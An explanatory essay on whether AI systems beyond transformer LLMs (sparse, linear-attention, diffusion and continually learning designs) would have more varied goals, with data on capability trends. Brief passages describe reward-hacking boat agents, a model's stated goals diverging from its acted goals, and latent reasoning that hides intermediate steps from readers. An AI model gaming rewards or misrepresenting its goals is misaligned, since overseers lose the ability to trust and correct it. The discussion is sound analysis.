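# Will future AI be built differently from large language models, and would its goals be more varied?

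## What do "a different architecture" and "goal diversity" mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to act as an assistant or agent. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Some researchers expect LLMs to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and then to systems well beyond that. Others expect AGI to come from a quite different kind of machine, perhaps one that learns more like an animal.

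How future AI systems are built matters for what they would try to achieve, because an LLM takes much of its behaviour from human writing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the news site Transformer that a network trained on a huge sample of human thought seems to inherit an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). A system that learned everything from its own trials would not have that starting point. Whether its goals would be more varied depends a good deal on what "different" and "varied" mean.

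### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Training changes the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading general-purpose models use one network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network relate each position in a sequence to the others, for example by linking a pronoun to the earlier noun it refers to.

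Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers cut a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network guesses each token from those before it. The quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token that really came next, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula with the sign flipped, as a quantity to maximise. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning: the network acquires behaviour by learning to produce what a demonstrator, here the writer of the text, would have produced.

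Even models from outside the largest companies are trained on trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more from carefully chosen material such as long documents, code and records of AI agents at work.

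After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network again learns by imitation, this time from examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess by RL, playing against itself and adjusting towards the play that won. The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward, and for a chess program it can be as short as "one point for a win, minus one for a loss". When developers apply RL to an LLM, the user's query is the situation, the response is the action, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

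The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) summarises it, people pick the better of two answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the LLM then trains to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, used in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and by Ettinger and colleagues, trains on such pairs without a separate RL step. Practice varies more than textbook accounts suggest. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during RL, whereas the training outline for the largest K2-Horizon model goes straight from pretraining and its extension to RL with automatic scoring.

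RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is based on that automatic scoring. The model attempts a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a verifier scores the answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the objective as the expected value of r(o, a), where o is the model's output, a is the reference answer and r is the verifier's score. This formula doesn't require the model to resemble a human writer, so the model can reach the answer by any method that passes the check. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist models this way, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and then merged their weights into one model.

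Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of 2025, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). In a longer extract on Willison's weblog, Karpathy adds that it used computing power that companies had originally meant for pretraining. Pretraining still took longer for the open models. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the base model of their 32-billion-parameter system took about 47 days, and everything after that took about 9. The biggest companies may well divide their effort differently.

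Finally, tools and memory mostly sit outside the network. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a code test, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes LLMs moving from short conversations to jobs with hundreds of alternating steps of reasoning and action. The program provides memory in a similar way, by storing notes and adding them to the model's text later. The model's weights don't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses this because people often think a chatbot that remembers their name has learned something.

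### Four things that can change

People who predict that AGI will need "a different architecture" may mean a new network, new data, a new training signal, or a system that keeps learning while in use. Strictly, the architecture is only the structure of the network and its surrounding parts, while a paradigm is the combination of all four ingredients. Researchers can change each ingredient while leaving the others mostly unchanged, and they have done so for at least three of the four.

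A model's network can change without a change in its training data or objective. K2-Horizon includes a conventional 32-billion-parameter model and a sparse one, in which only a fraction of the weights are active for any given token. The team trained both on the same text with the same prediction objective, and the sparse model nearly matched the conventional one with a seventh of the active parameters. Sparsity is a real change of architecture, though there are bigger ones among leading systems. It would be surprising if that change alone gave the two models very different goals.

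The same architecture can be trained on very different data. In 2022, as Transformer recounts, researchers trained an early GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network's internal activity came to represent the board. It had built a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. A driver uses one when she judges where the car ahead will be if she brakes now. The evidence on such models is mixed, because a later transformer predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. Still, the Othello network was a transformer trained on next-token prediction without any human prose, which suggests that being a transformer is not enough to make a network behave in a human way.

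The least noticed change in what "LLM" means is in the training data. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus are synthetic (machine-generated). Much of that material reworks human text, so human writing still influences the model, though now often indirectly.

A model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) can still be shaped by human writing, depending on what the reward function rewards. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* describes a method in which the model predicts the next segment of ordinary internet text and is rewarded when its prediction matches the original. *RLP* (2025) also uses RL in pretraining, rewarding reasoning that helps the model predict the text that follows. Both methods pull the model towards human writing.

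The last difference is when the system learns. Developers of today's LLMs train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. In continual learning, a model keeps learning during use and retains what it learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant whose weights shift each time a user accepts or corrects a suggestion, so that after six months it is no longer the model that the safety testers examined. Later learning could also overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses the term more loosely, to include saved memories and agents that revise their own instructions. Some current products already learn continually in this looser sense, but frontier models do not yet do so at scale in the stricter sense.

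Most serious proposals for a successor change several things at once. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants networks that predict abstract summaries of video and other sensory data, combined with a component that acts and learns from the consequences. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, has founded a company to build AI that learns from experience and play without imitating human data. His approach mainly changes the data and training signal, so the result could be very unlike an LLM even if it used a transformer throughout.

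### Three ways to say that LLMs will not get there

The same looseness affects the sceptics' slogan. "LLMs will not get to AGI" can mean at least the following:

1. The present recipe will not get there, however much computing power and data developers add.
2. No transformer trained on text will get there.
3. No language model of any design will get there.

A commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a 2023 post by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to use learning principles closer to the brain's, drew much the same distinctions. Someone who doubts only current methods can still expect AGI from a transformer whose weights keep changing in use. Someone who doubts all text-trained transformers can still expect it from a different network trained on the same text. Only someone who rules out all language models must expect AGI to come from a system that isn't based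 on predicting language, and this view most directly calls into question the inheritance from human writing.

Public statements are often weaker than they sound. LeCun, as quoted in Transformer, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Taken literally, this rejects only the current approach of scaling LLMs, although his research programme shows that he believes something stronger. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. If they are, the current approach will fall short, but a transformer trained on text might still reach human-level AI, since the missing ideas could be additions to an LLM. Yuan Cao thinks that a language model alone cannot invent truly new things, but his start-up's hybrid design still uses LLMs, combined with explicit symbolic reasoning.

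Byrnes has changed his wording more than his position. In June 2026 he added a note saying he regretted the word "plateau". He now says LLMs might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at other important things. A rising benchmark score is therefore evidence against his view only if the benchmark measures something he expects LLMs to stay bad at. He also thinks the kind of RL that worries him, in which a system plans with a learned world model, could run on several kinds of network, and that which one is used matters little for safety.

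### What counts as a goal

A goal, in this sense, is what a system steers towards even when circumstances change. Suppose an AI agent books the cheapest flight to Lisbon. That one booking is weak evidence of its goal. But if the agent tries a travel agency when the airline's website fails, then picks another airline when prices jump overnight, an observer has some reason to say that it is after a cheap flight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly describes advanced agents as adapting their strategies to reach goals when conditions change.

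*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a formal measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to ascribe a goal to something in so far as doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such a measure is not objective, because it reports how well a chosen formal model fits the system, and a different model could fit differently. This objection seems right, but two systems could still be compared under the same test, and the debate about paradigms mostly needs such a comparison.

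Goals also differ in how long they last. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals from one interaction to the next. An agent on a job of several hundred steps does have a goal, but the user supplied it, and it may end with the job. A model could also have tendencies that persist across jobs, such as seeking the user's approval in every conversation. These tendencies are more interesting for comparing designs because they come from how developers built the system rather than from a user's instructions.

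A goal is distinct from the training signal that produced it. In the early days of OpenAI, researchers trained RL agents to steer boats in a racing game. The researchers wanted the boats to finish the race, but the reward function rewarded hitting targets along the way, and the agents drove in circles collecting points. It is not obvious what the agents' goal was. If someone moved the targets to another part of the course and the boats went after them, "hit targets" would be a good description. If the boats kept circling over empty water, they would have learned a habit that had earned points in training. Both possibilities fit the same reward function and training behaviour. Similarly, an LLM trained to predict text need not have accurate prediction as its goal when it works on someone's code.

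A system's stated goals may also differ from the goals it acts on. The boats had no language, but an LLM was trained on countless people's descriptions of their hopes, and it could produce a fluent account of its own goals whether or not that account matched its behavior. Such statements are some evidence of its goals, but they need to be checked against its behavior in situations where the stated goal and its alternatives would lead to different actions.

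### Range and spread

"More diverse goals" can refer to the range of possible goals or the spread of actual goals. The range is all the goals that a way of building AI could produce. The spread is how much the goals of the AI systems existing at one time differ. Either can increase while the other decreases.

Imagine ten AI systems built by a method that can produce only five different goals, with two systems for each goal. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and in 40 of those pairs the two members have different goals. Then someone invents a method that could produce any of a hundred goals. It works so well that nine of the ten systems are soon copies of a single model built with it, and the tenth has some other goal. The range has gone from five to a hundred, while the number of pairs that differ has dropped from 40 to 9. (Counting pairs treats any two distinct goals as equally far apart, which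 is crude; two systems that both want to help people but disagree about privacy are closer than either is to one that hoards computer chips.)

Range matters most for judging how far the next system's goals could be from what its developers intended, while spread matters for judging whether many AI systems would compete, check one another or all fail in the same way. The orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any goal, is about range in its widest sense and doesn't imply anything about spread.

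Goal diversity also depends on things that have little to do with network design, such as how many companies can afford to train a network. When a company uses one set of frozen weights in a million conversations, it is running a million copies of the same model, and they all share any lasting tendencies it has. If those copies could keep learning, each in a different workplace, their tendencies could diverge after release even though they all began with the same network, data and training signal.

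## How far have leading systems already moved from the 2017 design?

Developers have changed the transformer substantially since Google researchers published it in 2017. By late 2026, some of the largest open models had no layer that worked exactly as the original did. But nearly all of these changes reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts or run large networks. The models still get most of their knowledge by predicting text, and their weights still stay fixed after release. Some experimental designs go further, and the most interesting would let a network learn while people use it.

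### How attention works and what it costs

Before 2017, most language software used recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) explains that this made training slow, because each step needed the result of the one before it, and made links between distant passages hard to learn. In a transformer, each position draws directly on the others instead of on a running summary, so the hardware can process a whole training text at once. Google's announcement of the design, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), reported that transformers translated English into German better than recurrent networks did.

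Attention itself takes a few steps. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers, which researchers call a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information a position can supply, and the value is the information. In "The nurse lost her umbrella", training will tend to produce a query at "her" that matches the key at "nurse". For position t, the layer multiplies the query by every key up to that point, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

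a(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

o_t = Σ_i a(t,i) v_i

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of each key, o is the output, and the sums run over all positions up to t. Each layer does several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

Long texts are a problem for full attention because the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 8,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, needs around 32 million comparisons per head. A text of a million tokens is 125 times longer but needs around 500 billion, about 15,600 times as many. A layer that did a fixed amount of work per token would need only 125 times as much computation. A full-attention model's total computation grows by a factor of less than 15,600 because its other layers do a fixed amount of work per token, but at a million tokens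 attention accounts for most of the total. Long texts also take more memory, because while the model writes, it keeps the key and value of every earlier token in a cache, which grows 125-fold.

This mattered little for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, a limit the essayist Gwern called one of its most frustrating. It matters for agents because everything an agent reads and does on a long job is added to the text the model has to process. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, describes the quadratic growth in computation as a bottleneck for both long documents and long reasoning.

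### Using a small part of a large network

The oldest of the big departures changes the feed-forward network rather than attention. This network is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and it holds many of the weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The sparse K2-Horizon model from the previous section uses such layers.

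Developers have greatly reduced the share of a model's parameters used for each token. Mixtral, a well-known open model of December 2023, used about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, or 28%. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or under 4%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts. Activating only a small share of parameters is close to standard among leading open models. The ones that *K2-Horizon* compares have 375 billion to 975 billion parameters and activate 23 billion to 55 billion.

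Guruprakash and Krithika note that such models are harder to serve because the router spreads work across the hardware unpredictably. But the K2-Horizon pair showed that the training text and objective can stay the same, so it would be odd to call this a new paradigm.

### Cheaper attention

DeepSeek's engineers kept attention but reduced how much of it each token requires. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. In one, the network compresses the cached keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, a small component called an indexer rates all the entries, and the layer attends only to the highest-rated ones. In the other, the network compresses much longer stretches into single entries and attends to all of them. Both keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, since recent text usually matters most for predicting the next word. At a million tokens,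 the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache, even though it activates more parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further by sharing cached entries, and often the indexer's choices, between layers. When the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation for writing one more token rises by only a quarter. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model would have needed nearly 390 gigabytes. The new model's 40 layers are also split into two halves, and most of a prompt can skip most of the computation in the upper half. This suits agents, which read much more than they write.

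Moonshot took a more radical route, linear attention, which partly brings back the recurrent network. Suppose a layer drops the exponential from the attention formula and just adds up the values, each multiplied by its raw score. Then the terms can be regrouped:

o_t = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_t) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

Because the sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve the query, the layer can keep it as a running total, a matrix S, and never go back to the earlier tokens. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head of a linear layer in Kimi K3 keeps one 128 by 128 matrix instead of a growing cache. An ordinary head with keys and values of length 128 would use that much storage after 64 tokens.

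A matrix of fixed size can't hold a million tokens exactly, and new entries blur old ones. A model with only linear layers would probably lose track of a serial number from 300 pages earlier, so developers build hybrids that also include full-attention layers. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 are linear and 24 use full attention. The full-attention layers can still look up the serial number, and the linear layers do most of the other processing. This design needs about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons that 93 full-attention layers would, but the number of comparisons still grows by a factor of 15,600 in the example above.

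Moonshot removed Kimi K3's remaining full-attention layers in K3.1 Pro, an update released on 4 November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 linear layers and replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse kind, in which each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions. Some computation still grows quadratically with input length, because an indexer has to rate all the earlier positions for each query, but in DeepSeek's version this takes much less computation than full attention.

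| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Main way of relating positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | Attention over compressed entries, sparse in some layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | The same |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup memory | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | Sparse attention, with entries shared between layers |
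| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 69 linear layers, 24 full-attention layers |

Other developers have chosen similar mixtures. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines attention with state-space layers. Like a linear-attention layer, a state-space layer keeps a fixed-size state and updates it with each token. The idea comes from control engineering, but the mathematics is close to that of linear attention. Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another hybrid, combining Moonshot's linear layers with sparse attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes hybrids that avoid full attention by limiting their remaining attention layers to a window of recent tokens, which keeps memory constant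 at any length. According to the same paper, linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens, so the change brings little benefit for short chats.

*Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's report on a much smaller forerunner of K3, claims that its hybrid outperformed full attention in a fair comparison on short texts, on long texts and in RL. This is a developer's claim about its own design, though Moonshot then spent the money to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on it. Claims about the full-size model are harder to interpret. Moonshot says that K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but it credits new training methods and data as well as the new architecture (Kimi, 2026). Guruprakash and Krithika say that people often credit a new design with gains that came from data or budget. They cite RoBERTa, a 2019 model that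 beat its predecessor, BERT, with the same architecture and better training.

Not every change saves money. Kimi K3 has "attention residuals", which let each layer vary how much it draws on each earlier layer. The usual practice, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, is to add up all the earlier layers' outputs equally. Raschka reports that attention residuals give a small, consistent improvement and add about 4% to the training cost. DeepSeek-V4 also changes the connections between layers, but differently. These changes improve the network, but they don't alter what the system learns from or when it learns.

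DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence on that point. Its engineers rebuilt much of the network for V4.1-Flash, but they say that the training after pretraining contained "no algorithmic innovation". As with V4, it consisted of supervised fine-tuning, RL and distillation (training one model to match the outputs of others). They changed the data the model learned from, which included large numbers of machine-made tasks for agents. They also trained the model on images along with text from the start of pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens in all.

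All of this concerns open models, whose developers publish technical reports. The strongest systems are closed, and their makers say little about architecture. Guruprakash and Krithika, whose information on closed models runs to 2024, found that OpenAI had not published parameter counts and that Anthropic had not published the architectural details of its deployed models. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Either of those two could be a hybrid or use a less familiar design, and outsiders would have no easy way to tell. Still, the open models are close enough behind to show that a developer can depart a long way from the 2017 design and remain competitive. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models on reasoning by about three to six months.

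### Writing and reasoning in a different order

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at a time over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. Some versions can revise earlier choices. The training resembles that of BERT, which learned to restore hidden words, usually 15% of a text. A diffusion model learns to restore any share of a text, up to all of it, so it can generate text from blanks alone. The main attraction is speed, since the model can need far fewer passes than there are tokens.

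Text diffusion is a bigger change than sparse attention, because the model no longer has to settle each word before generating the next. But the network is still usually a transformer, and it is still trained to reproduce what people wrote. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 both still generate one token after another. DeepSeek has an extra component that drafts several tokens ahead to save time, but the main model then checks the draft.

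Looped and latent-reasoning models can work through intermediate steps without writing them as text. An ordinary LLM working on a hard problem writes out its steps and reads them back. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports a criticism from Google DeepMind research that written reasoning is more like leafing through old notes than having a memory one can update. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a word, so it can do more computation on a hard step. In latent reasoning more generally, the model feeds lists of numbers back to itself in place of words.

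Unlike diffusion, reasoning in internal states could change what training produces. Written reasoning uses human vocabulary, and the model learned its habits for writing it in pretraining. If RL shapes a chain of internal states that need not be put into words, human text constrains the intermediate steps less, and people would find them much harder to read. But a looped model can start with the same pretraining on the same text as any other LLM, and how far its reasoning drifts would depend on how much RL follows and what it rewards.

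### Layers that learn during use

Linear attention has an odd feature that makes it more than a way to save money. Kimi K3's linear layers use a refinement called the delta rule. Instead of just adding each new token to the matrix S, the layer first checks what the matrix already returns for the new key k, and then corrects the error:

S ← S − β (S k − v) kᵀ

The product S k is what the matrix currently returns, v is what it should return, and β sets the size of the correction. (K3's version also lets old content fade.) The correction is the same operation as one step of ordinary neural-network training. The error ½‖S k − v‖² has gradient (S k − v) kᵀ with respect to S, and the rule moves S a little way against that gradient. So, in a narrow sense, a model with such layers trains a small part of itself as it reads.

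This is learning during use only in a narrow sense, for two reasons. The matrix learns only to associate keys with values from the current text, while the main weights, which determine the keys and values, don't change. The matrix also normally starts empty with each new text, so if a user corrects K3 on Monday, the network will hold no trace of the correction on Tuesday. The "memory" in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a lookup store of 196 billion parameters, is even further from learning during use, because training fills it before release.

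Titans, a design from Google researchers, extends the idea by using a small neural network as the memory instead of a matrix. A network can store more complicated associations than a matrix. Its weights are updated as the text comes in, with larger changes for surprising text. Nested Learning, a later proposal by some of the same researchers, treats the whole model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some weights change every few tokens, others rarely, and the slowest hardly at all. On this view, the sharp line between training and use is just a choice today's developers make about how fast weights change.

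These designs matter most for the question of when a system learns, but the answer also depends on how developers use them. A developer could run a Titans-like model and wipe its memory after every conversation, which would make it a better way to handle long texts, much like K3. With the same layer, the developer could instead save the changed weights for each user or workplace and continue from them, which would be continual learning in the strict sense.

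Leading open models have not taken that second step. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, another term for learning during use, among the future paradigms that efficient processing of long texts might make possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning at the time of use, but much of what it covers is learning only in a looser sense, such as picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The ability to process long texts may reduce demand for models that learn by changing their weights. If an agent can reread a million tokens of its own history with little compute, a company may prefer that to a model whose weights change after the safety tests.

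### Betting on the transformer

Two researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, have a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?* on the prediction market Manifold. Traders there have put the chance at 64%. On Metaculus, a rival site, 19 forecasters gave 98% to the question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

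The word "like" probably explains part of a gap that large. Under the explicit rule in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a transformer if it relates positions to each other mainly through attention layers, including linear attention. Kimi K3 fully meets that rule. It would fail a rule that counted only the 2017 form of attention, because just 24 of its 93 layers use that form. A hybrid made mostly of state-space layers would be even harder to classify, because the mathematics of those layers is so close to that of linear attention. The models at the top of most benchmarks are also closed, so the judges may have to guess how they are built.

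On the loose reading, which the bet's wording seems to support, the proposition looks very likely to come true. That would be weak evidence of whether AI has changed in ways that matter for its behaviour, because "Transformer-like" could well include a diffusion model or a model that learned continually from its users, while it might exclude a state-space model that only predicted the next word of human text. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer for a related reason, expecting researchers to put their effort into RL methods and mostly stop searching for new architectures.

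Some money is going the other way. On 18 June 2026 Huxiu reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, was leaving Google for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* puts the deal that brought him and others back to Google in 2024 at $2.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, saying Shazeer would lead its work on AI architecture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told students that he would bet on another architecture as big an advance over transformers as transformers were over recurrent networks. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, takes this as a sign of what is coming.

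*Transformer* suggests that the transformer's staying power looks less certain if even Shazeer is looking beyond it. That seems fair, but it is weak evidence, because every large developer has people working on architecture, and their work includes designing attention that uses less compute as well as replacing it. Shazeer's record is consistent with either improving the transformer or replacing it. He was also an early developer of mixture-of-experts layers, which once looked like a different kind of network and which companies now treat as a standard part of the transformer.

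## Can systems built on language models become more capable than people?

The best argument for language models is that they keep getting better. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. Its researchers estimate how long each task, usually a piece of software work, takes a skilled person, then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and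 warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The test therefore can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

Scores on two other tests had more room to rise. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out what to do, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard surrounding program, which allows a fair comparison between models, and 99.9% with a program that used memory features designed by OpenAI. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI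 mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch corrected the problem set between those dates, but the corrections can't explain most of the increase.

Transformer concludes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that most leading researchers expect more data and computing power to keep improving the models in the near term. That seems right, but models could keep improving for a while and still level off below human ability, and high scores on one kind of task may not carry over to another. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the tasks agents could complete with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those they could complete with 50% reliability. It also found that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Sceptics think weaknesses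 like these have deeper causes that scaling won't remove.

### Do small errors add up?

Because each token that an LLM writes becomes part of the text it reads next, Yann LeCun argues that mistakes will pile up. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the familiar form of his argument. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, then the chance that n tokens in a row are all right is

(1 − e)^n

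With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this comes to 37%. With n = 1,000, it is about 1 in 23,000.

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of error, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that even under these assumptions, small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The model could do tasks ten times as long, though its score on an exam of single-step questions would rise by less than one percentage point.

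They then tested whether the error rate was constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet even for the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter model answering without written reasoning, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

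The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes there were in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as it began, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) similarly suggests that a model may register internally that its output was wrong and still continue in the same way. So LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was false for these models, but they did worse than his formula predicts.

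Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before answering, did not have this problem. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn. R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. These numbers are out of date because the models are from 2025. But a change in training was enough to remove the effect, even though the models still wrote one token at a time.

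The assumption that mistakes are never repaired is weaker still, because a system can check its work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading LLMs working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and then failed completely. The team gave each move to a fresh copy of a model, which saw only what it needed for that move, and sampled answers until one answer was k votes ahead. If a single sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

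1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p = 0.99 and a move needs a lead of four votes, the system accepts a wrong move about once in 96 million moves. The chance of any mistake in the puzzle is then about 1%, whereas under LeCun's formula the same p would make success practically impossible. The team's system did finish the puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models.

The puzzle is easier than most work, though. The researchers specified the steps in advance, and voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Nobody can list in advance the million small steps an agent would need to take to run a company for the next five years. *LEAD* (2026) finds that larger models make fewer errors per step but that long tasks still have to be broken into parts. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for a single unbroken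 chain of reasoning, under idealised assumptions, and finds that resets between segments limit the decay. LeCun's argument is best understood as a reason not to let a model run on unchecked, which developers of agents already try to avoid.

It is less clear how agents fail on realistic tasks. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's data fitted a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a half-life of an hour would succeed at half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks, as LeCun's formula implies. Ord later withdrew this conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate fell as tasks went on.

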